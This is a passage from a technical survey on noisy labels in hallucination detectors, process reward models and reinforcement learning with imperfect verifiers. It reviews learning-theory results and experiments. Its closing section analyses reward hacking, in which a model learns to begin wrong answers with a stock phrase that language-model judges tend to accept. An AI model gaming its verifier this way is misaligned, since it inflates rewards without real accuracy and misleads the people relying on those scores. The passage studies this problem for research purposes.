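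Running more continuations makes correct steps less likely to be mislabelled, but faulty steps more likely to be labelled correct. Suppose the model reaches the right answer 20% of the time from one correct step and 10% of the time from one faulty step. With eight continuations, the correct step is mislabelled 17% of the time and the faulty step 57% of the time. With 32, the rates are about 0.1% and 97%. The second rate is far above one half, so no Massart cap holds. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models the noise as random flips to make the mathematics tractable, but acknowledges that the real noise depends on the step. It also finds that steps labelled "correct" based on very few successful continuations behave like mislabelled ones and harm training.

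Several methods use agreement between labellers to find reliable labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) started with 860,000 examples and kept the roughly 40% where a language-model judge and the continuation method agreed on the location of the error. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step, a model trained on these examples did significantly better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. *DC-W2S* (2026) also checks whether labellers give consistent labels to similar steps. Like majority votes, both checks miss mistakes that labellers share.

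A method that takes less work gives every step the label of the final answer. If a 20-step solution first goes wrong at step 15 and reaches a wrong answer, its first 14 steps are labeled incorrect even though they are correct. *TrajSelector* (2025) trains on such labels but adds a third category, "buffer", to account for some of the uncertainty.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) presents a model that learns from whole-trace labels which steps are likely to be wrong. The researchers replaced 5% to 20% of the correct training traces with faulty ones still labelled "correct". This is the kind of mistake that ruins the rule of accepting only what every consistent verifier accepts. The model's scores on ProcessBench tended to fall as the noise increased, but the paper describes the method as robust to it.

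## Detecting false statements in the limit

The theorems so far bound how often a detector is wrong after a given number of labels. An older branch of learning theory, which began with Gold's 1967 work on inferring a language from example sentences, studies only whether a learner's guesses eventually become right and stay right. This is called learning "in the limit". *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to detecting false statements made by language models.

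### The detection game

All possible statements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A "language" is the set of statements that are true in one possible world. The detector is given a countable list of languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The list includes K, the language of the actual world, but the detector is not given K's position in it. The set G contains every statement that the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

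An adversary reveals the statements of K one at a time, in any order, as long as each one appears eventually. After each statement, the detector may make finitely many queries about whether a given statement belongs to G or to a given language. It then outputs whether the model hallucinates. The detector succeeds if all its outputs are correct from some step on, although it receives no signal that it has reached that step.

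This detector classifies a whole model, whereas the detectors in earlier sections classify single answers. In the running example, 5% of the answers are incorrect, so the detector should classify the model as hallucinating.

For example, Karbasi and colleagues let the statements be numbers and Lᵢ the multiples of i. If K is the set of even numbers, a model that produces the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does. They add that no detector can succeed on this collection. This seems to be a slip, because the smallest number in Lᵢ is i, so the smallest number revealed so far eventually identifies K.

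### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a collection exactly when a learner can identify K in the limit, meaning that the learner's guesses eventually settle on K. The proof converts each kind of algorithm into the other.

At step t, the detector takes the identifier's current guess for K and checks the first t statements on the numbered list. If one of them is in G but not in the guess, the detector reports that the model hallucinates. Once the guess is right, false alarms stop, and the detector finds the model's first false statement as soon as t reaches that statement's number.

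Given a detector, the identifier tests languages as if they were models. At step t, it takes L₁ to Lₜ, discards any that lack a statement already revealed, and runs the detector on each remaining language in place of G. It guesses the first language in which the detector finds no hallucination. A language that lacks some true statement is discarded once the adversary reveals that statement. A language that contains all of K plus other statements is consistent with everything revealed, but the detector eventually classifies it as hallucinating.

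Angluin showed in 1980 that a learner can identify a collection of languages exactly when each language L in it has a finite "tell-tale" set of its own statements, and no proper subset of L in the collection contains that whole set. Few collections meet this condition.

Detection fails for a simple collection with one world in which every statement is true and, for each n, a world in which only statement n is false. The first world has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of statements is also true in some world whose one false statement lies outside the set. Suppose the model can produce every statement, and the adversary begins revealing every statement except statement 1. The detector must eventually declare that the model hallucinates, since statement 1 may be false. The adversary then reveals statement 1 and withholds another unrevealed statement until the detector declares a hallucination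 again, and keeps repeating this step. Every statement is eventually revealed, so the model does not hallucinate, but the detector declares infinitely often that it does.

The difficulty arises only when G is infinite. If G is finite, a detector can keep declaring that the model hallucinates until every statement in G has appeared among the true statements.

### Adding labels of "false"

In the second version of the game, the adversary presents every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector then exists for every countable collection. The detector raises the alarm once a statement labeled "false" is in G. If the model doesn't hallucinate, this never happens. If the model does hallucinate, G contains a false statement, and the adversary must eventually present that statement with its label.

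Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. The support is limited, because the rule never generalises from one statement to another. It makes no use of the collection of languages and detects an error only after an expert has labelled one of the model's false statements. In practice, reviewers label a tiny share of what a model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs.

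Other kinds of feedback might also help, such as the computational trace of a machine that accepts the true statements. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) cites a result by Peng, Saberi and Velegkas that a learner who sees this trace can identify K in any collection of languages that Turing machines accept. The learner can then detect hallucinations too, by the first conversion above.

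Karbasi and colleagues assume clean training data so that their impossibility result can't be attributed to corruption. For their positive result, however, correct labels are a substantive assumption, and they leave open whether detection still works with noisy negative examples. The question still seems open. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reviews many papers on noisy examples for generators but mentions none on detection from noisy labels.

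### One permanent wrong label

Some of the answer follows from the definitions. The arguments about labelled statements here and in the next two parts are deductions, not published theorems.

Suppose each statement gets one permanent label and exactly one label is wrong. If the wrong label marks a true statement "false" and the model can produce that statement, the detector raises the alarm forever, even if the model makes no false statements. Labeling a false statement "true" does less harm, because the detector still catches the model if it produces any other false statement.

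No other rule can fix this for every collection. Suppose the collection contains two worlds that differ only on statement x, which is false in the first and true in the second. The reviewers label x "false" and everything else correctly, so they make no errors in the first world and one in the second. A model that produces x and every statement true in both worlds hallucinates only in the first. The detector receives the same labels in both worlds, so whatever it declares is wrong in one of them. The same happens if the reviewers leave x unlabelled.

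A single mistake can also defeat a learner that is supposed to see only true statements. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider the worlds in which exactly one statement is false. With clean data, the learner can guess that the false statement is the lowest-numbered one not yet revealed. If the data may include one false statement, the adversary can reveal every statement, and the stream then fits all of these worlds equally well.

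Li and colleagues mainly study data made up of pairs of statements, where the learner knows only that one statement in each pair is true and the other is false. For the same collection, every correct pair contains the one false statement. The learner finds it despite any finite number of wrong pairs by counting how many pairs omit each statement. With ordinary labels, one mistake is enough to make the learner fail, because only one label in the whole stream marks the false statement.

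### How many wrong labels a collection can survive

If at most k labels are wrong and the detector is given k, detection is possible exactly when every two languages in the collection differ on at least 2k + 1 statements. If two languages differ on 2k statements or fewer, the adversary can label half of those statements according to one language and half according to the other, so that at most k labels are wrong whichever language is true. With at least 2k + 1 differences, the detector can pick the first language on the list that contradicts at most k labels. The true language K always meets this condition, and every earlier language eventually contradicts at least k + 1 labels. Li and colleagues prove a threshold of the same form for using pairs to distinguish two languages, also because the adversary can split the contradictions between the two.

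A detector can tolerate a finite but unknown number k of wrong labels if every two languages differ on infinitely many statements. It scores each language by adding its index to the number of labels seen so far that it contradicts, then picks the language with the lowest score. If the true language K is L_z, its score never exceeds z + k, so the detector never picks a language with an index above z + k. Each of the other remaining languages differs from K on infinitely many statements, and at most k of those have wrong labels, so its score grows without limit and eventually exceeds K's.

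In the multiples example, if K is the set of even numbers and three labels are wrong, L₂ scores at most 2 + 3 = 5, which rules out L₆ and everything after it. The closest rival is L₄, which differs from L₂ on 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. Even if all three wrong labels fall on these numbers, L₄ contradicts the labels on the other two and scores 4 + 2 = 6. Once the numbers 1 to 18 have labels, the detector picks L₂ and never changes its choice. If one of the wrong labels marks 4 as "false", the original rule permanently flags a model that produces only multiples of 4. The new rule overrides that label because the other labels show that K is the set of even numbers.

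Whether the number of wrong labels is finite depends on their cause. The scoring rule can handle occasional slips. But a reviewer who wrongly believes that a treaty dates from 1951 will also mislabel every rewording of that claim and every longer statement that includes it. One mistaken belief therefore produces infinitely many wrong labels, which the rule can't handle. For the same reason, two worlds that differ on a single fact usually differ on infinitely many statements, as the rule requires.

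### Labelling the same statements again

Suppose reviewers label every statement infinitely often but make only finitely many mistakes in total. From some step on, the majority label is right for every statement. A detector that applies the original rule to the majority labels therefore works for every countable collection.

The detector can fail even if the majority label for each statement is eventually right, because at any time there may be some new statement whose majority label is still wrong. In the collection with at most one false statement, suppose again that the model produces every statement. The adversary labels statement 1 "false" each time it comes up, and everything else "true", until the detector raises the alarm. It then labels statement 1 "true" from then on and repeats the process with another statement. Every statement is in fact true and gets only finitely many wrong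 labels, but the detector keeps raising false alarms forever. The same attack worked when the detector saw only true statements, except that there the adversary withheld statements instead of temporarily mislabelling them.

Stephan (1997), in *Noisy inference and oracles*, studied this type of noise, in which correct data appear infinitely often and each incorrect item appears only finitely often. He proved that learning in the limit from such labels is exactly as powerful as learning from clean labels with an oracle for the halting problem and a single guess that can't be changed. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general. Even with the oracle, one guess isn't enough for the collection above, because a later statement may be false however many have been true so far. Case, Jain and Stephan (2000) write that for learning from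 labelled data, this noise "in effect, destroys negative data".

Independent mistakes are easier to handle. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a majority of m labels is wrong to e^(−0.18m). The detector can ignore statement i until it has at least 11.2 ln i labels, or about 155 for the millionth statement. The expected total number of wrong majorities after that point, across all statements, is then finite, so with probability 1 the detector eventually stops making mistakes.

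### Why producing true statements is easier

In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced a related task called generation in the limit. A generator sees examples from K and must eventually output only new statements from K. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, including collections for which no learner can identify K.

The collection with at most one false statement shows why. At step t, let the generator output any unseen statement with a number above t. If statement n is false, the generator never outputs it after step n. It doesn't need to learn which statement is false or whether one is, and wrong examples can't make it fail. But a detector judging a model that can produce every statement has to determine whether one of them is false.

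Generators also tolerate contamination in much harder collections. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) first studied this with finitely many false examples. One method is to use only the second half of the examples seen so far, since all the false ones eventually fall in the first half. A generator can discard half its data because it doesn't need every true statement. A detector that discarded old labels would lose the evidence against statements it had already seen marked "false".

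In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) let the adversary insert infinitely many false examples and leave out infinitely many true ones. They prove that generation remains possible for all countable collections if and only if the share of false examples tends to zero. Jain's 1994 work on identification had already measured contamination by its density.

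Their algorithm ranks the languages, with L₁ at the top, and moves a language down whenever too many of the examples contradict it. K moves down only finitely many times, while a language that doesn't fit the data keeps falling. The algorithm then intersects languages from the top of the ranking down, for as long as the intersection stays infinite, and outputs a statement from the intersection that hasn't appeared yet. Once K is among the intersected languages, every output is true, even if all the other languages are wrong.

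A detector fails under such contamination even if it also receives labels for false statements. Suppose two worlds agree on infinitely many statements, and some statement is true in the first but false in the second. The adversary labels everything as in the first world and presents statements on which the worlds differ only at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. In the second world, at most six of the first million labels are then wrong, and the share of wrong labels tends to zero. A model that produces exactly the statements true in the first world hallucinates only in the second, but the detector receives the same stream in both and so can't tell whether the model hallucinates. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for pairs. No learner can tell any two languages apart if the number of wrong pairs may grow without limit, even as slowly as log log n.

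For some collections, generators also fail when the share of false examples stays above zero. Suppose there are 11 subject areas and 11 possible worlds, and in each world all the statements in a different area are false and everything else is true. The adversary cycles through the areas, so about 9.1% of the examples are false in every world. Any statement the generator outputs is false in one of the worlds, and the data don't show which world is actual. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that if the share of false examples stays at or below c, generation remains possible for every collection of at most 1/c languages. With a limit of 10%, no collection of ten or fewer languages can cause this failure.

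*Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) shows that for every i, some uncountable collection allows generation with i false examples but not with i + 1. In another uncountable collection, a generator can succeed with any finite number of false examples, but only if it knows the number in advance.

A generator loses much of this tolerance if it has to cover a substantial part of K. Under one measure of coverage, it can still cover at least an eighth of K when the number of false examples is finite. With infinitely many false examples, even if their share tends to zero, no generator can guarantee covering any positive fraction of K for some collections. Mehrotra and colleagues show that coverage becomes possible again if the adversary can't present hard examples too early, an assumption based on the practice of training models on easy material first. Identifying K and detection from true statements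 alone both remain largely impossible under that assumption, because the conversion between the two tasks works for any order of examples.

### What a limit result leaves out

A theorem about the limit guarantees that the detector makes its last mistake at some finite step, but doesn't bound that step. In the game with labels, the detector can't catch a model until a reviewer has labelled one of its false statements. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, so labelling them all isn't practical. The scoring rule for finitely many wrong labels can also be very slow. If K is the millionth language on the list, L₁ starts with a lead of almost a million points, and the detector may keep choosing L₁ until L₁ has contradicted about a million more labels than K has.

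Calculating a sample size requires an assumption about where the statements come from. Mehrotra and colleagues cite earlier work that assumes examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and gives nearly tight bounds on how many clean examples identification and generation need. Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to carry over to random data, but they give no sample sizes for detection.

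They also put no limit on the detector's computing power. In Mehrotra and colleagues' work, a generator that faces finitely many false examples only needs to be able to check whether a given statement belongs to a given language. Several of their other algorithms need answers to harder questions about the languages, and a program may be unable to compute those answers.

The game also doesn't measure how often the model makes false statements, so one in a trillion counts the same as one in two. A model that samples its words gives some probability to almost any string, so unless the developer excludes very unlikely outputs from G, nearly every real model hallucinates by this definition. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a version in which the detector only has to decide whether the density of false statements exceeds a threshold, and leave it as an open problem. Panigrahi and colleagues have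 studied a similar relaxation for generators, which allows errors to continue forever at a limited rate. They show that for every rate β above zero, some uncountable collection allows generation with errors at rate β but at no lower rate.

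## Experiments with noisy labels and noisy verifiers

Most of the theorems assume that the class H contains a perfect detector. Real detectors are usually language models that make many mistakes even after training on clean labels, so only experiments can show how much wrong labels hurt them. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measure this for hallucination detectors, for a score based on a model's uncertainty, and for verifiers that supply rewards. In all three, the wrong labels come from chance, a fixed rule or labellers' mistakes, not from an adversary who picks the most harmful labels.

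### How often real labellers are wrong

Chen and colleagues tested a language-model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four benchmarks that require answers to agree with source documents. They report its accuracy, the share of its flags that were right, and the share of errors it caught. We can calculate α and β from these three figures. The table also includes the rates for rule-based checkers that Gupta and Joshi cite. The last column shows the share of all labels that would be wrong at the running example's base rate of 5%, assuming β is zero for the checkers.

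| Labeller and material | α | β | Wrong labels at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, TRIVIA+ | 29% | 18% | 28% |
| Judge, RAGTruth | 21% | 14% | 20% |
| Judge, Dolly | 27% | 35% | 27% |
| Judge, HaluEval | 24% | 13% | 24% |
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 7–14% | near 0 | 7–13% |
| Rule-based checker, general science | 42–65% | near 0 | 40–62% |

All these labellers satisfy α + β < 1, so a learner could in principle recover from their mistakes if the mistakes were random. Only the worst science checkers have an error rate above one half, which makes plain ERM fail. But every labeller in the table has error rates far above the worst-case limits for a 5% base rate, which are 2.5% for ERM and 5% for a randomized hypothesis. The judge dates from 2024, and newer models may do better, although Valjakka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's mistakes also depended heavily on its instructions.

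Published error rates often have different denominators. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. α is instead the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, a 38% share means that α is about 20% when the checker accepts 60% of all answers, and about 60% when it accepts 20%.

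### Training on wrong labels

TRIVIA+ is the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from 3,224 answers by three language models, 35% of them unfaithful to the source. Up to six annotators labelled each answer. Besides the final labels, the benchmark has four noisy sets:

- **Weak supervision:** the judge's verdicts replace the human labels.
- **Dissenting worker:** the researchers pick an annotator at random and use that person's label wherever it differs from the final one, adding more annotators until enough labels are wrong.
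- **Dissenting label:** they replace randomly chosen final labels with a label from an annotator who disagreed.
- **Random flips:** they flip labels regardless of the answer.

Random flips match random classification noise. Dissenting labels are closer to Massart noise because only contested answers can flip, though the flip probability is not guaranteed to have an upper bound below one half. The other two sets preserve a particular labeller's error patterns, so only the adversarial model is certain to cover them.

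The researchers trained three kinds of detector on these labels and tested them on clean ones. The fine-tuned detector is Mistral-7B, a small language model whose weights they adjusted on all but the longest 16% of the training examples. The few-shot detector is the judge with three labelled examples added to its prompt. The prompt-optimized detector uses a version of that prompt rewritten by an automatic tool. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught.

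| Training labels | Fine-tuned | Few-shot | Prompt-optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-verified | 72.7% / 0.663 | 73.8% / 0.692 | 71.8% / 0.670 |
| Weak supervision | 70.1% / 0.643 | – | – |
| Dissenting worker | 69.8% / 0.638 | 74.4% / 0.692 | 72.9% / 0.675 |
| Dissenting label | 68.4% / 0.632 | 73.0% / 0.685 | 71.8% / 0.675 |
| Random flips | 73.2% / 0.631 | 73.3% / 0.687 | 69.8% / 0.656 |

The fine-tuned detector lost between 0.020 and 0.032 in F1. Its accuracy fell by as much as 4.3 points, more than half of its lead over a detector that always returns "correct" and is right about 65% of the time. Under random flips, its accuracy didn't fall. Still, a loss of this size would be unsurprising even with purely random noise, because Chen and colleagues had only about 2,600 answers for training and validation. At η = 15%, the noise factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is about 2, so random flips are roughly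 equivalent to halving the training set.

In the study's introduction, the researchers write that answer-dependent noise significantly hinders detection, while random noise does not. In their training experiment, however, they saw no significant difference between the two. The test set has 645 answers, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. The researchers also cite Dawei Zhu and co-authors (2022), who found that BERT, an older language model, coped with randomly flipped labels in text classification but not with answer-dependent mistakes from weak supervision.

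A developer with only noisy labels might do worse than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues chose the score threshold for the fine-tuned detector that gave the highest F1 on the clean test labels. The best threshold moves when labellers make one kind of mistake more often than the other, and choosing it on clean labels corrected for that shift.

The few-shot detector's performance barely changed, although its examples were probably quite noisy. The researchers drew them from answers on which the judge and the label disagreed. If 15% of labels flip at random and the judge is right 75% of the time, about a third of those disagreements come from a wrong label, so on average one of the three examples is mislabelled. This did little harm because even correct examples didn't help the judge, which scored 74.9% with no examples and slightly less with three correct ones.

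### Testing on wrong labels

Chen and colleagues also trained detectors on clean labels and tested them on noisy ones. They also tested the judge itself and SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether a model gives consistent answers when asked again. The table shows measured accuracy.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Judge | Few-shot | Prompt-optimized | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-verified | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.8% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
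| Weak supervision | 74.7% | – | 93.0% | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| Dissenting worker | 71.0% | 72.4% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| Dissenting label | 69.2% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| Random flips | 57.8% | 66.4% | 65.6% | 64.8% | 60.5% |

Random flips in the test labels make detectors look worse than they are, by a predictable amount. The judge is wrong on 25.1% of answers, so with η = 15% the disagreement formula gives 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.251, or 32.6%. That is an accuracy of 67.4%, compared with a measured 66.4%. The formula is also within about a point for the few-shot and prompt-optimized detectors, and all three detectors rank in the same order as on clean labels. It doesn't fit SelfCheckGPT or the fine-tuned detector, because the researchers chose a new threshold for those two on each set of test labels.

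Labels from a judge can reverse the ranking of detectors. On clean labels, SelfCheckGPT is the most accurate of the five detectors and the prompt-optimized detector is the least accurate, but on the judge's labels SelfCheckGPT is more than 16 points behind the prompt-optimized detector. The few-shot and prompt-optimized detectors use the same language model as the judge and make the same mistakes.

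The size of the overlap follows from the numbers. Two sets of verdicts disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so

disagreement = η + err − 2 × (share of answers on which both are wrong).

The few-shot detector is wrong on 26.2% of answers, the judge is wrong on 25.1%, and they disagree on 7.0%. Both are therefore wrong on about 22% of answers, so the judge shares about 85% of the few-shot detector's mistakes. The study reports a noise rate of 15% for all four sets, but that can't be right for weak supervision. If a detector is wrong on 26.2% of answers but disagrees with only 7.0% of the labels, at least 19.2% of the labels must be wrong.

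Dissenting labels from people fall between these extremes. The judge's measured accuracy under dissenting-worker noise was 72.4%, five points higher than it would have been if its mistakes were unrelated to the annotators'. By the same formula, the judge was wrong on about 42% of the mislabelled answers, compared with 25% of all answers. The same answers tend to be difficult for people and for language models.

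People can clean a test set by checking the labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared ways to find such labels in image and tabular data. The most reliable method averages a model's predicted probabilities over the whole of training, then selects the labels that disagree most with these averages. It works because a network usually learns the general pattern before it memorises individual wrong labels. It should therefore miss a labeller's habitual mistakes, which the network learns as part of the general pattern.

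### A score that hardly depends on its labels

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) report that their detector works as well with half of its labels flipped as with none. Labels carry no information when half of them are flipped, so noise tolerance cannot explain this result.

The detector, called the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), uses the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a probability distribution. The entropy of that distribution is zero if the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more options. CES takes the mean and the maximum entropy over an answer and computes

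CES = √(F(mean) × F(maximum)),

where F(x) is the share of tokens in a set of reference answers whose entropy is at most x. If 60% of reference tokens have an entropy at or below the answer's mean and 96% at or below its maximum, the score is √(0.60 × 0.96), or 0.76. A higher score means that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

The method uses labels only to choose its reference answers, which are those labelled "correct". Villani and colleagues randomly flipped between 0.1% and 50% of the labels and repeated each test 30 times for 80 combinations of model and data set, with 500 answers in each. They measured ranking quality by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

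| Labels flipped | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6531 |
| 10% | 0.6532 |
| 20% | 0.6531 |
| 50% | 0.6530 |
| No labels used | 0.6531 |

The last row is a version of CES that uses all the answers as its reference. With half the labels flipped, the reference is a random half of the answers, which has nearly the same distribution as the full set, so the two versions should score about the same. The experiment shows that CES with clean labels does no better than either of these.

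This is because F never decreases as entropy rises, so an answer with both a higher mean and a higher maximum than another can't get a lower score, whatever the reference. The labels can affect the order of two answers only when one has the higher mean and the other the higher maximum. Even then they have little influence, because correct and incorrect answers have similar entropies. In the median experiment, F would differ by at most 10 percentage points if it were built from incorrect answers instead of correct ones. About 27% of answers are incorrect, so adding them all to the reference changes F by less than 3 points.

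Flipping labels might do more damage to the threshold. A developer who wants false alarms on at most 5% of correct answers could set the threshold at the score that 5% of the answers labelled "correct" exceed. If some of those answers are really incorrect, the threshold will tend to be too high and the detector will miss more errors. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't measure this effect.

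Label flips chosen by an adversary could also damage the ranking. The adversary could relabel most correct answers as "incorrect" so that only those with the lowest entropies stay in the reference. F would then equal 1 for everything above that range, and the detector would give many answers the same score. Villani and colleagues tested only random flips. Their "clean" labels came from a language-model judge, and they used the same 500 answers to build the reference and to measure the ranking.

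### Rewards from an imperfect verifier

Wrong labels have a more direct effect when they serve as rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a problem, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each answer it rejects. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. The verifier's mistakes therefore affect what the model learns to write, including the next batch of answers the verifier judges.

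*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* treats the verifier as a channel with two error rates. ρ₀ (β in this report) is the probability of accepting an incorrect answer, and ρ₁ (α in this report) is the probability of rejecting a correct one. Both rates are constant, so the noise is class-conditional, with the usual condition that α + β < 1.

The backward correction replaces the observed reward with

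(observed reward − β) / (1 − α − β).

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. The verifier accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, so the average corrected reward for a correct answer is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. For an incorrect answer, the average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give, but as with the corrected loss, the correction increases variance.

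The forward correction needs only α. It multiplies the update for each answer by α if the verifier accepted the answer and by α − 1 if the verifier rejected it, which here means 0.2 and −0.8. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for an incorrect one. Training therefore makes incorrect answers less likely, and because probabilities add up to 1, correct answers become more likely.

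Under these assumptions, though, uncorrected rewards also push the model in the right direction on average. The verifier accepts correct answers 80% of the time and incorrect ones 10% of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, so only the difference between these rates matters, and the noise makes the average update 0.7 times as large. Any advantage of the corrections has to come from how practical training programs process small batches.

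The training algorithm in this study, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against others to the same problem by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group are correct and the verifier judges them correctly, their rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. If the verifier wrongly rejects one, that answer scores −2.65 and each of the others scores 0.38, so a single mistake pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer.

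This normalisation also cancels both corrections, since each only shifts and rescales the rewards. The researchers therefore bypass it in the corrected runs, which makes the comparison with ordinary GRPO harder to interpret because the runs differ in normalisation as well as in their use of α and β.

### Results with artificial noise

The researchers trained small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. They report that with artificial noise at α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, both corrections nearly matched training on clean rewards. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, the noise also damaged abilities unrelated to mathematics. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60.7% to 50.0% after uncorrected training, but was 60.8% with the backward correction and 61.3% with the forward correction.

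A harder test made the noise depend on the format of the answer. The verifier accepted 20% of incorrect answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% of correct answers in risky formats, such as decimals. A fixed formula based on the problem and the answer determined whether the verdict was flipped, so resubmitting an answer always gave the same verdict. All the flip rates are below one half, as Massart noise requires. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Pass@1 is the chance that one answer is right, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight is right.

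| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 39.7% |
| Uncorrected rewards | 17.6% | 35.4% |
| Backward correction | 31.2% | 43.0% |
| Forward correction | 31.9% | 43.6% |

Uncorrected training left the model worse than no training, even though a correct answer was always more likely to be accepted than an incorrect one (at least 55%, against 20%). A single value of α can't correct for two different rejection rates, yet both corrections gained more than 13 points over uncorrected training. This suggests that some of the gain comes from dropping the group normalisation. The forward correction performed about equally well with values of α somewhat above or below the true one. The backward correction was more sensitive, and got worse when the researchers overestimated the rates.

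### Estimating α through appeals

With a real verifier, α is unknown, so the researchers estimate it during training by sending a random tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier, a small language model called TinyV. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,024 answers. About 62 of the 624 rejected answers go to TinyV, and if it overturns 10 of those rejections, about 100 of the 624 were wrong. The estimate of α is then 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. To smooth out chance variation, the program keeps a running average, giving each new estimate a weight of one tenth and the previous average a weight of nine tenths.

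The method assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV makes no mistakes. If TinyV also accepted 5% of the 524 rejected answers that really are wrong, the estimate in this example would rise to 24%. In one training run, TinyV overturned 27% of the rejections it reviewed.

The table shows average pass@1 with real verifiers and no artificial noise.

| Model | No training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
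|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction with appeals beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points, a much smaller gain than under artificial noise. The plain checker was slightly better on pass@8 for two of the four models. The judge was a worse source of rewards than the checker in every case, and it left Llama-3.2-3B worse than before training, probably because judges accept more wrong answers, which trains the model to repeat them. Appeals without the correction helped only one of the four models.

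### When the model can exploit the verifier

The corrections assume that, among correct answers and among incorrect ones, the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to how the model writes. But wording can influence real judges. The paper cites results in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of incorrect answers that began with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and the judge accepts every correct answer, 5% of ordinary incorrect answers and 66.8% of incorrect answers that begin with the phrase. Without the phrase, the model is rewarded for 33.5% of its answers. Adding the phrase raises that to 76.8%, whereas doubling its accuracy to 60% would raise it only to 62%. Training therefore favours adding the phrase over solving more problems correctly. As the model uses the phrase more often, β, the share of incorrect answers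 the judge accepts, rises from 5% towards 66.8%, so a value measured at the start of training soon becomes too low.

Training in this example steers the model towards answers that the judge grades incorrectly, much as an adversary would, even though nobody chooses the wrong labels. The paper shows that the remaining bias depends on the covariance between the verifier's mistakes and the model's choice of wording, and recommends strengthening the verifier when that covariance is large. Its format-dependent experiment tests only a mild version of the problem. A model could get more reward by writing fractions instead of decimals, but no format made the verifier more likely to accept a wrong answer.
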